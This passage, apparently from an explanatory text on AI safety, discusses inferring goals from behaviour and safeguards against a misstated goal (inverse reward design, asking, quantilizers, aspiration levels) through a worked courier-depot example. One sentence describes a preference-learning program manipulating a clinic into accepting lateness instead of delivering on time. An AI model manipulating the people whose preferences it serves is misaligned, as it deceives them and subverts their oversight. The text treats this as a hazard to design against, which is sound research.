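They also give an example in which a goal and a prediction offset each other. Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her goals are opposite, but the action is the same. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help an observer identify her goal, much as the verified figure helps at the depot. Looking at how she calculates would also help, but only if the observer can tell what each part of the calculation represents.

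An observer therefore has to assume something about how goals lead to behavior. The earlier method for recovering a world model from an agent's choices relied on the agent being good at achieving known goals. Researchers who infer people's goals often assume that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If a driver takes the back road out of habit, researchers may conclude that he values it. Even the depot's test relies on the program using the figure it receives and trying to maximize its goal.

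### Safeguards against a wrong goal

Designers who doubt a stated goal can make the system treat it as evidence about the intended one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method, **inverse reward design**, in 2017. It assumes that people choose a goal that would produce good behavior in the situations they have in mind. Suppose the depot wrote its goal when all its vans used the motorway, where nobody walks. The omission of pedestrians is then no evidence of how much they matter. If the program assigns equal probability to pedestrian penalties of 0, 0.10 and 0.25 on the back road, that road's expected value is about 0.76, and the motorway ranks first. If the vans had already been using the back road, the omission would suggest a low penalty.

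The drawback is that the program is cautious in unfamiliar situations. If the back road is harmless, the program loses 0.08 by avoiding it. The main objection is that the program needs a realistic model of how people misstate their goals, and it must consider that pedestrians might matter. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe applies here too, because stating a goal is also behavior.

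The program could instead ask before acting. If the depot's answer reveals which of the three costs is correct, the program takes the back road when the cost is 0 and the motorway otherwise. Asking raises the expected value from 0.80 to about 0.827, so it is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.027. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the goal this way during use, since their theorem covers only goals fixed in advance. They do not establish when such updating would prevent catastrophe.

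Asking people what they want works only if they know the answer and the program doesn't influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that learns preferences from behavior can gain by changing the behavior. For example, it might be easier for a courier program to persuade the clinic that lateness is acceptable than to deliver on time.

A **quantilizer**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, samples from the better actions instead of taking the top one. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans the depot's drivers have used before. It ranks them by the stated goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the base distribution.

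Suppose the records contain 1,000 equally common plans. One takes the van through a school playground, which gives it the highest stated score and a true value of −1. The other plans have an average true value of 0.75. Their average is 0.85 among those in the top 10% by stated score and 0.88 among those in the top 1%.

| Rule | Chance of the playground plan | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
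| Pick any recorded plan | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.83 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.69 |
| Take the top plan | 100% | −1 |

A quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. This limit is stricter than a KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy with a small divergence made an extreme error a million times more likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make it at most ten times more likely.

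The program often passes over the best harmless plan, and it can't invent a plan that the base distribution lacks. The main objection is that the protection depends on the base distribution. If one recorded plan in ten is harmful and all the harmful plans score well, the top 10% may all be harmful. The protection also weakens if the program quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of ten steps could become up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution.

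Finally, the program could aim for an **aspiration level**. If the level is a stated value of at least 0.80, both roads qualify, so the program may still choose the back road. Requiring an expected value of exactly 0.80, which the motorway meets, removes the incentive to push the score higher. But the depot then gives up any real improvement above that level.

The main objection is that the program can reach a target in more than one way. Taking the back road with probability 5/9 and waiting otherwise also has an expected stated value of 0.80, but its true value is only about 0.74. With thousands of plans available, the program could reach the same average by mixing very dangerous plans with useless ones, so the depot would still need a rule for choosing how to reach the target.
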